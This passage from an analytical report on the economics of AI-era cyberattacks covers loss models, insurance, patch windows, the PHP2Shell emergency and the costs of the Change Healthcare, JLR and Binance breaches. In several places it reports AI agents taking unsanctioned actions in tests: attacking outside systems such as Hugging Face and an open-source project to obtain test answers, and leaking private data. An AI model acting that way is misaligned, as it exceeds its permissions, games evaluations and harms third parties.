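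AISI's November follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions in simulation, and Mythos 5 did so most often. When models held back, some gave harm or scope as the reason, and others gave practical obstacles. Models often gave both kinds of reason, so the split between them is only approximate. But an agent that stops only because of a practical obstacle may carry on once it is capable enough to overcome it.

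### How these losses differ from those of crime

The number of criminals doesn't limit unsanctioned attacks. The number of tasks that people give to agents does, so the loss formula needs a different start:

**expected annual loss = agent tasks × share that lead to an attack × probability of success × damage per success**

Total losses can grow even as agents become safer. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year, one in 10 million leads to an attack on an outsider, 10% of those attacks succeed, and each success costs $300,000. That makes 100 attacks, 10 successes and a yearly loss of $3 million. If the use of agents then grows tenfold while better training halves the share of tasks that lead to an attack, the yearly loss rises to $15 million.

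An agent without a profit motive also chooses different victims. A criminal needs a victim who can pay enough, but an agent looking for a file or a way into another system doesn't need its victim to pay. Mythos 5 targeted an open-source project because the project's code might help it solve a test. Victims like this may have little money and no security staff.

Each attack could well do less damage than a criminal one, because locking the victim's files would not help an agent get test answers. Agents can still do harm by accident. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal OpenAI service, and during the Hugging Face attack an agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

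The agent makes no demand, so the victim can't negotiate or pay to end the attack. A threat of prosecution won't deter the agent either. But usually a company is running the agent and can shut it down, help the investigation and perhaps pay compensation. The victim first has to identify that company. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model had been involved.

### Who pays?

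In Irregular's case, a developer supplied the model, a testing company misconfigured the environment, and the website's owner had left a basic flaw open. Each could argue that one of the others should bear the loss. A legal dispute over this would add to the total cost.

Insurance raises a similar problem. A typical cyber policy covers ransoms, lost business, system repairs, investigators and legal costs, but most are written for losses caused by a specific security event, such as someone getting in without permission. If another company's agent breaks in, the victim's policy probably applies much as it would to a human intruder. A company's own agent is a harder case. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix flaws, after which the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. No conventional hacker is involved, and the agent had permission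 to be in the network.

Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording for such cases. They are mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE says a conventional cyber incident remains covered if AI caused it, and calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, where the intruder used stolen credentials and software flaws as a person would, but it leaves unclear whether a policy would cover the case of the agent that already had access.

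Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not count as a cyber event. Companies such as Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI that performs badly or produces false information, but a business could buy both kinds of policy and still find that neither clearly covers what its agent did.

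Insurers also have little claims history to price from. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, considers the Hugging Face attack significant because it grew out of a harmless task, according to Snape. But the task was a hacking test with the safeguards turned down, which is less harmless than ordinary office work, so an insurer that based its prices for office agents on that attack would probably charge too much. Waiting for years of claims could leave insurers charging too little in the meantime, because both the agents and the number of tasks people give them are changing quickly.

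## Can defenders fix flaws before automated attacks reach them?

The number of successful attacks depends partly on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Someone has to find and report the flaw, and the software's maker has to confirm it, then write and test a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch on all its machines, because an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable.

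A delay at any stage can leave systems exposed even when the other stages go quickly. In April 2026 cPanel, which makes software for managing websites, published fixes for all its supported versions about 28 hours after confirming a serious flaw. But webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that the hosting company KnownHost had seen attempts to exploit the flaw on 23 February, about 64 days before cPanel's public warning. Patching faster after the warning couldn't have prevented any earlier break-ins, but finding the flaw sooner or restricting who could reach cPanel from the internet could have.

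### Why a patch also informs attackers

A patch changes the part of the program that contains the flaw, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can usually see roughly where the flaw was. Releasing the patch reveals this even if the maker keeps its public description of the flaw vague. ExploitGym withheld the patches from the models for this reason.

On 17 July 2026, the developers of WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. According to University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the warning.

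Holding a patch back is also risky, because someone else may find the flaw or already be exploiting it. Makers of important software therefore often give the patch secretly to the largest operators first and publish it for everyone else on an agreed date. This arrangement, called an embargo, protects many machines before attackers can study the fix, but each extra participant makes a leak more likely.

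### The exposure window in numbers

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. These 30 days are the half-life, and the share of systems still open is:

**share still exposed = ½^(days since the patch ÷ half-life)**

| When attacks begin | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1.5 | 97% exposed | 71% exposed |
| Day 60 | 25% exposed | Almost none |

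If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, attackers who need 60 days to build an exploit will find 25% of the systems still unpatched. If AI cuts those 60 days to a day and a half, they will find about 97% unpatched. Patching ten times as fast would lower this only to about 71%. To get it back to 25%, defenders would need to patch half of the remaining systems every 18 hours.

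These percentages count only the systems open when attacks begin, so they can understate what faster patching achieves. Averaged over all systems, including those already patched, a system stays open for about 42 days after day 1.5 with the 30-day half-life and about 3 days with the 3-day one. Faster patching would therefore reduce the number of victims by more than 90% for a slow attacker who works through targets one at a time, but by only about a quarter for an attacker whose agents could reach every open system within hours. AI could thus weaken the protection from patching in two ways, by bringing the first attack forward and by letting attackers reach more targets before they are patched.

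### How long attackers and defenders take

Published measurements of how quickly attackers exploit flaws use different definitions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an average time to exploit for 2025 from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average for 2018. The security company Rapid7 measures how long flaws take to enter the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Surnow, writing for CSIS, describes a fall in the time from public disclosure to "weaponization", which her article doesn't define. For defenders, *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), quotes Verizon's 2026 data-breach report on how long organisations take to fix flaws.

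| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to exploit | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) | Help Net Security; Kutscher |
| Median time to enter the US catalogue | 8.5 days | 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Mean time to enter the US catalogue | 61 days | 28.5 days | Rapid7 |
| Disclosure to "weaponization" | 2.3 years (2018) | 1.5 days (2026) | Surnow |
| Time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | CIS, from Verizon |

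The −7 days means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Attackers could still have exploited most of the flaws only after they were patched. For example, if exploitation of nine flaws begins 5 days after the patch and exploitation of a tenth begins 115 days before it, the average is −7 days. Mandiant also bases its report on its own investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more zero-days than ordinary crime does.

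A patch is still useful after the first attack. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 before Microsoft had released patches, and three more exploited it afterward. Prompt patching could have stopped those three.

Rapid7's mean is far above its median, probably because a few flaws enter the catalogue very late. The date of an entry also reflects when the US cyber agency, CISA, learned of the exploitation and listed the flaw, which may be some time after the first attack.

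The figures that Surnow repeats are the hardest to use. The one for 2018 is 2.3 years, about 13 times Google's 63 days, so the two sources can't be measuring the same thing. One dataset might include every flaw for which anyone wrote an exploit, while another includes only flaws that attackers used against real victims. The measured period can start when the flaw becomes public or when the patch comes out, and it can end with a demonstration, a first attack or an official listing.

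The average time to exploitation also tends to look too short for recent years, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit half of each year's flaws after 1 day and the other half after 1,700 days. The average for 2018 is about 2.3 years, because all of that year's cases have happened. For 2026, only the fast half has happened so far, so the average is 1 day, even though attackers have not changed. The CSIS figures may not have this fault, but anyone using them in a loss estimate should check for it first. Google's and Rapid7's figures support the weaker claim that attackers have become considerably faster.

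Defenders have meanwhile become slower, and they have more to fix. Verizon found that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The number of flaws open at once is their arrival rate multiplied by how long each stays open. With 50% more arriving and each staying open a third longer, that number about doubles. This is approximate, partly because Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* describes the 11-day increase in the time flaws stay open as a change in the median, while CIS calls it a change in the mean.

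Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data and 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so even perfect patching would do little about the other two-thirds. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as a way in for the first time in the 19 years of its report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

AI explains little of this so far. Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview. Its researchers blame organisations' failure to keep up with patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Defenders were already falling behind before the much stronger models of 2026 arrived.

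Attackers ignore most flaws. According to Rapid7, they exploited 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. An organisation that knew which flaws attackers would exploit could fix those first and leave the rest for later. But cheaper exploits could raise that share, and exploits that are developed faster leave less time to work out which flaws attackers will choose.

### The PHP emergency

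In October 2026, defenders had to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, while attackers were already trying to exploit them. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, allowed an outsider without a login to run code on a server under the right conditions.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why they left it unfixed. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code, and each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The small security team decides by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so the work repeatedly stalled.

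AI-assisted research changed their assessment. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws, for which Calif had working exploits. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits. Since several teams found the same two flaws in such a large program, a maker who knows of a serious flaw cannot count on attackers missing it.

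The PHP Foundation's security staff made fixing the flaws their top priority, and the patches came out 71 days after Calif's report. The project used part of that time to get fixes to the biggest web hosts under an embargo (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

News of the flaw leaked shortly before the planned release, with rumours spreading on social media from 19 October. One source was a forum user who didn't know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, and said it couldn't release it sooner because the fix was still being prepared.

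Early that day, the software supplier Chainguard published packages with the fix before anyone else. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the patch while all other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploitation justified the decision, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unconvincing. Amazon's records give Lorenc some support, since they show an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Even so, the early release protected Chainguard's customers by putting everyone still waiting for the fix at greater risk.

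The PHP Foundation told all users to update at once in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in the meantime. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs.

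Attackers responded within the hour. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) gives counts from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites.

| Period | Attempts that Cloudflare saw |
|---|---|
| 10 hours before the announcement | Thousands |
| First 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands |
| Within 2 hours | Hundreds of thousands |
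| By the next day | Millions |

Yet on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen no successful attacks. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than the agency had expected. But a researcher at the start-up Tolmo said his group had built a working exploit in less than a day. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

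### What followed

Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Twenty-four firewalls is a small number compared with millions of attempts, but an intruder who controls a firewall can use it to keep access to the network behind it.

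One emergency release was also not enough to complete the repairs. Another PHP flaw that allows outsiders to run code became public on 23 October, and PHP was still preparing its fix in mid-November (Arghire (2026), *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Meanwhile, the PHP Foundation had decided to leave a third PHP2Shell flaw, possibly the one disclosed on 23 October, for a routine release because, it said, the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin (2026), *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire (2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

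Irei asks whether the response to PHP2Shell was an overreaction. The small number of known victims can't settle this. The flaws were difficult to exploit, the largest hosts had the patch early, and many owners closed their sites while they updated, and any of these might explain the low number. Whittaker credits both the embargo and luck, and warns that the next flaws may be easier to exploit. The precautions also caused losses, because Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and a bank loses business during an outage even if nobody attacks it.

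### Equipment that rarely gets a patch

Many systems will probably stay vulnerable to PHP2Shell for years. VirusTotal, a Google service that examines suspicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, showed versions that the PHP project no longer patches. Not all of these addresses are exploitable, since some may have other protections. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

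The earlier calculation changes if half of all systems are never patched. If the owners of the other half patch with a half-life of 30 days, 62.5% of all systems would still be vulnerable on day 60. Shortening the half-life to 3 days would reduce that to 50%. Beyond a certain point, faster patching by careful owners protects few additional systems, and the number of victims depends on how many systems nobody maintains.

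Some of this equipment sits at the edge of company networks. Kutscher describes spying groups that target routers and the devices that let staff connect from home, because these usually can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. One kind of malware on such devices has stayed in place for nearly 400 days and routinely survives repairs and restarts. Patching a device closes the way in, but it doesn't remove an intruder already inside. The 24 firewalls in the PHP2Shell campaign are also edge devices, and an owner might not know that a firewall contains PHP.

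The remaining options are to replace old equipment, disconnect it or restrict who can reach it. Sometimes the maker will help, as cPanel did by preparing fixes for versions it had stopped supporting. Richard Horne of the NCSC blames organisations that keep obsolete systems running to save money. That is often fair, but a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner may have to either keep using it with a known flaw or pay a great deal to replace it.

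### Using up the old flaws

Software makers are now fixing flaws at a record rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that major suppliers fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October. Project Glasswing and similar programmes report many of the flaws. The NCSC had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

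In the long run this could favour defenders, because the supply of old flaws is limited. The PHP2Shell flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, and up-to-date servers are no longer vulnerable to them. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, its maker finds and fixes 10% of them each month, and new code adds 5 a month. About 318 flaws remain after one year and 126 after two, and the number eventually settles at 50. If new code adds 50 flaws a month instead, the number settles at 500, so the outcome depends as much on the quality of new software as on the search for old flaws.

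Adkins and colleagues suggest that makers could use AI agents during development to find and repair flaws before a program is released. Customers would then have no patch to install, and attackers would never get an old version to compare with the new one. They also imagine organisations using agents to write their own patches for other companies' software. Organisations would not have to wait for the maker, but it would be unclear whether the patch is correct, whether it works with later updates and who is liable if it fails.

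For now, defenders can fix flaws only as fast as people can review the reports. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the small, partly volunteer team must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Whittaker notes that PHP's reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. CIS describes backlogs so large that some programmes for reporting flaws, including curl's, have closed.

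More patches also mean more work for the organisations that install them, and each patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. A burst of fixes could therefore increase successful attacks for a year or two before attacks fall because fewer flaws remain. Companies that install updates automatically would get most of the benefit early, while slower ones would have a growing list of unpatched flaws that attackers can read about.

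### Why defenders automate less

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains why Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and it can try again after a failure. A defender's agent often gets no clear sign of whether it has succeeded. It also acts on live systems, where a patch that breaks remote access or a rule that blocks the wrong traffic can cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

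A small risk that a patch will break something can outweigh the benefit of installing it quickly. A hypothetical automatic patch with a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 outage has an expected cost of $500. Installing it a week sooner is worthwhile if that lowers the chance of a $1 million breach by 0.1 percentage points, an expected saving of $1,000, but not if it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, a saving of $100. Attackers exploit so few flaws that many patches probably aren't worth rushing, but a company can't always tell in advance which ones.

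Chismon doesn't conclude that defenders should avoid AI. The NCSC suggests judging each use by factors such as how far an action reaches and whether it can be reversed, and starting with low-risk work such as summarising reports about attackers. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also discuss using AI to harden systems and detect threats.

In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage". They own the network and can change it, put sensors anywhere in it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacker has to discover all of this from inside without being noticed. The agency adds that defenders get this advantage only if they invest in it. For example, a company gains nothing from being able to inspect its own network if it still doesn't know whether it runs PHP.

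Defenders can stop some fast attacks without AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that attacks spread automatically long before current AI. The WannaCry ransomware moved between networks without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, although it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because someone activated its off switch. A patched machine resists such an attack however fast it spreads. But AI speeds up the earlier work of finding flaws and building exploits, so defenders have less time to install that patch.

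Chismon's account probably describes the next year or two better than the NCSC's longer view, because approval procedures, old equipment and small maintenance teams change more slowly than AI models. The British government is trying to shorten that period. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The project also aims to find and fix weaknesses automatically, but Chismon says making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

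## Why might each successful attack cost its victim more?

Some attacks will succeed no matter how quickly defenders patch. The cost of each one depends on how much the intruder can reach, how long the victim takes to recover and how much money there is to steal. Three recent cases show how large these losses can be. Two of them happened before any AI model had taken over a whole simulated network, so victims could already lose billions without much help from AI.

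### Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles payments between American care providers and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the US Senate that a criminal group known as ALPHV or BlackCat locked Change Healthcare's systems with ransomware on 21 February 2024. The attackers got in through an old server that required only a password to log in, according to *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*.

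UnitedHealth Group (2025) reported that the attack cost it $3.09 billion before tax in 2024. About $2.22 billion was the direct cost of responding, which covers investigation, repairs and support for care providers, and $867 million came from disruption to its own business. The company incurred $633 million of the total in the last three months of the year, long after the attack. UnitedHealth also lent care providers $9.03 billion, about half of which they had repaid by the end of the year. The $3.09 billion rightly excludes these loans, which become losses only if the borrowers don't repay them. It also excludes the care providers' own losses from the attack.

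The best-known estimate of losses from the attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) includes other businesses' losses as well as JLR's own. JLR stopped production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. JLR bore a little over half of this, and suppliers, dealers and other businesses bore the rest, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025).

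The CMC adds up six kinds of cost, including lost production, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain losses (Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists the main ones). Lost production is the largest. BusinessCloud reports that the CMC assumed JLR made about 5,000 fewer vehicles and lost £108 million each week of the shutdown, or £540 million over five weeks.

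That estimate may be too high. When the CMC published it in October 2025, it assumed that production would not fully recover until January, but JLR (2026) reported that production was back to normal by mid-November. Prolific North's *£1.9bn JLR hack “most economically damaging cyber event to hit the UK”* reports that other analysts had put JLR's loss at only about £50 million a week. A factory can also build some of the missing cars later, so a week without production doesn't necessarily mean a week of sales is permanently lost.

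JLR's accounts give a much smaller figure because they count fewer kinds of loss. JLR (2025) recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs for July to September 2025 and another £64 million for the following three months. The £196 million leaves out lost sales and higher engineering costs, as DIGIT points out. Profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million in the year to March 2026, but JLR (2026) also attributes the fall to US tariffs, competition in China and the end of its old Jaguar models. So the attack cost JLR more than £260 million, but it caused only part of the fall in profit.

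### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, more than four times what North Korean hackers took from Bybit in 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea for this theft too (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), but North Korea denies it. The $6.3 billion is the market value of the stolen coins, so it doesn't include the cost of the response or subtract any money Binance recovers.

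*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report. In June, an engineer working on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its coins, downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. A fake company put him through several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers.

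The internal tool is the only confirmed use of AI in the theft. Ori Segal, who runs a company that makes software for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were classic techniques, and that "None of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Segal's account fits the published sequence of events better, since a patient group of people could have done almost all of it without AI. But the attackers may still have used AI for steps that didn't require it. For example, they could have used a model to write the recruiter's messages without anyone outside the group knowing.

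By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. If Binance recovers all of that, its loss from the theft itself falls to about $3.5 billion. Binance also said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October (EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026)). Replenishing the assets protects customers by shifting the loss to Binance, but doesn't reduce it.

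### What could raise the cost

AI could make a successful attack cost its victim more in several ways. For most of them, there is evidence that attackers use AI this way, but not that victims lose more as a result.

| Possible cause | Observed | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Faster spread | Attackers with AI tools have gained privileged access within hours | Their speed makes recovery more expensive |
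| Sorting stolen data | A criminal has used AI to choose data and set a ransom | Victims pay more |
| Richer targets | AI agents have taken over a well-protected simulated network | AI made the largest real thefts possible |
| The victim's own AI tools | Attackers used one at Binance | They would have stolen less without it |
| Accidental destruction | Agents have caused minor disruption | An agent's mistake could multiply a victim's loss |

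A faster intruder can do more before anyone responds. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the Korean column *AI & Law*, describes a case Google published in September, in which an attacker inside a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. If a security team takes eight hours to respond, an intruder who reaches 10 servers an hour leaves it with 80 to check and perhaps rebuild, while one who reaches 40 an hour leaves it with 320.

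The loss would probably less than quadruple, though. A factory may have to stop when a few essential servers fail, and after that the loss depends more on how long it stays shut than on how many other machines the attacker has damaged. At the CMC's rate, each extra week of shutdown would have cost JLR £108 million. A faster attack therefore adds little to the loss unless it makes the recovery longer.

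The final step in stealing digital money is already too fast for most people to stop. At Binance, thieves used a script to empty five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes. AI could do little to speed that up, but it might have shortened the thieves' five months of preparation.

AI could also help extortionists work out what they have stolen. A gang with a million files may not know which ones would embarrass the victim or how much the victim can afford to pay. Blake Feldman, who works on incident response at the company Integreon, says AI has helped attackers understand the value of the data they reach (Hemenway, 2026, *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*). This is one practitioner's impression. In a documented case from 2025, a criminal used Claude to pick out data and decide how much to demand, but the case doesn't show whether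 the victims paid more than they otherwise would have.

In theory, the effect on ransoms could be large. Suppose a gang has ten victims, and the most that each would pay is $100,000, $200,000 and so on up to $1 million. If the gang doesn't know which victim is which and makes the same demand of all ten, the most it can collect is $3 million, for example by demanding $500,000, which six would pay. If it reads each victim's accounts and demands the most that victim would pay, it collects $5.5 million. The real gain would be smaller, because gangs can already look up a company's revenue and use it to negotiate.

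Better agents could also let attackers reach richer victims. AISI's Zero Energy test showed that an agent can take over a well-protected network when no security team is defending it, and companies with good protection often have more to lose. Real-world evidence comes mostly from cryptocurrency. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage, says that thieves had stolen more than $600 million by April and that groups linked to North Korea used AI to impersonate people and scan for flaws. But these groups were stealing very large sums before they had such tools, so the $600 million doesn't show how much AI added. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) predicts that AI will soon "turbocharge" thefts like the one at Binance.

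Companies are also giving their own AI agents access to email, files and payment systems. Lee warns that an intruder can misuse the permissions a company gave its agent for legitimate work. A login check won't stop this, because the account is genuine. Segal calls Binance the first large incident on the public record to involve this problem. The damage depends on what the company allowed the agent to do, so an agent that can only read documents is much less dangerous than one that can also change software or send money.

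The evidence is weakest for accidental destruction. AI agents have overloaded an internal service at OpenAI and copied private data into a public dataset, but neither mistake cost nearly as much as a major ransomware attack. The concern is still reasonable, because if an agent deletes a database by mistake, or loses the key needed to decrypt it, the victim can't get the data back by paying. A ransomware gang normally wants the files to be recoverable, since otherwise the victim has little reason to pay.

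Such mistakes could raise the average loss even if they were rare. Suppose an attack normally costs its victim $1 million, but in 2% of attacks the agent destroys something irreplaceable and the cost is $20 million. The average cost rises to $1.38 million, although 98% of victims still lose $1 million.

### What could lower the average

A victim can't pay more ransom than it can raise, however well an AI system sorts the stolen files. This limits what the gang receives but not what the victim loses, since a small company that can't pay may lose its records and close.

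Good backups reduce the loss by letting a company restore its systems without buying a decryption key from the attacker. They don't help with stolen cryptocurrency or a threat to publish private files. They also have to be out of the intruder's reach, and an AI agent that searches a network thoroughly may be more likely to find them. Even with intact backups, the company has to make sure the intruder is gone before it restores anything, and it loses business in the meantime.

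AI can shorten that work, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. It can also prevent some losses. According to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), Binance's AI systems blocked $10.53 billion in "risky funds" between early 2025 and early 2026. I wouldn't treat this as $10.53 billion saved, because some of the blocked transfers may have been harmless and some thieves may have tried again elsewhere. The systems dealt mostly with scams against customers, so they may be little use against an intruder who can approve transfers from Binance's own wallets.

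Detection also depends on people reporting what they did. Segal points out that an employee who runs a suspicious file during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal to his employer that he is looking for another job. Segal doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting such a mistake, which would cost almost nothing.

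Recovering stolen money also depends on speed. After the Binance theft, the thieves made thousands of seemingly automated transactions to hide where the coins had come from (Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Faster tracing would let exchanges freeze more of the money, but faster laundering would reduce the amount they could freeze.

The average could also fall without any victim being better off. If AI makes it worthwhile to attack small companies, many small losses will enter the average. In this invented example, attacks on large companies become both more frequent and more expensive:

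| | Attacks | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: large companies | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |
| After: large companies | 120 | $1.2 million | $144 million |
| After: small companies | 400 | $50,000 | $20 million |
| After: all companies | 520 | About $315,000 | $164 million |

Total losses rise by 64%, with large companies losing 20% more per attack and hundreds of small companies becoming victims. But the average loss falls by more than two-thirds, so looking only at the average would make attacks seem less harmful. Estimates of severity therefore need to separate victims by size.

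### Do small and foreign companies lose most?

Surnow argues that the heaviest losses may fall on small and foreign firms. Criminals can get more money from large companies, but those companies can also afford better security. Most of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview were multinationals, and the White House tried to stop foreign firms from using Mythos. Surnow infers that smaller and foreign companies will probably be denied access to the best defensive models in future too, and that they may be unable to pay for the computing and staff even if they get access.

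The largest known losses in dollars are those of very large companies, so the argument makes more sense if it is about losses relative to size. UnitedHealth's $3.09 billion loss was about 0.8% of its revenue for the year. A company with $1 million in revenue would lose 5% of it by spending $50,000 on investigators, lawyers and new equipment, and that could easily be its whole profit. Some of these costs don't shrink in proportion to the company, because even a small company needs someone to find out how the intruder got in.

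Small companies also have less cash to get them through a shutdown. At the end of March 2026, JLR had £6.9 billion in cash and available credit, and it had not drawn on its £1.5 billion government-guaranteed loan. Some businesses in its supply chain reportedly took out personal loans to stay in business, even though they had not been attacked themselves. The $9.03 billion that UnitedHealth lent suggests many care providers were in a similar position. Part of what small companies lose to cyberattacks therefore comes from attacks on their larger customers and suppliers.

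The claim that restricted models are the reason has less support. Surnow gives no figures for losses by company size, and access to Mythos would not have removed the known weaknesses in the cases above. Change Healthcare needed a second identity check on an old server. In the Binance case, Segal notes that running the coding test on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary simulated computer) would have kept the malware off the engineer's own computer. Most small companies also buy their software instead of writing it, so they benefit from the fixes that large suppliers make with restricted models.

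The argument is stronger for small software companies, which have to find the flaws in their own code, and for foreign companies in the same position. But instead of the most restricted models, they can use public models whose safeguards allow defensive work, or open-weight models, which AISI found to be 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. That delay puts them at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than having no AI help would.

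Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan the networks of small and foreign firms without giving those firms the model. This would solve the access problem and part of the expertise problem. But a company with no security staff may not have anyone who can fix the flaws the scan finds.

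## How much could one attack on many organisations cost?

The attacks on Change Healthcare, JLR and Binance each began with one victim. An accumulation event hits many organisations at once, so the total loss can be very large even if no single victim loses as much as JLR did.

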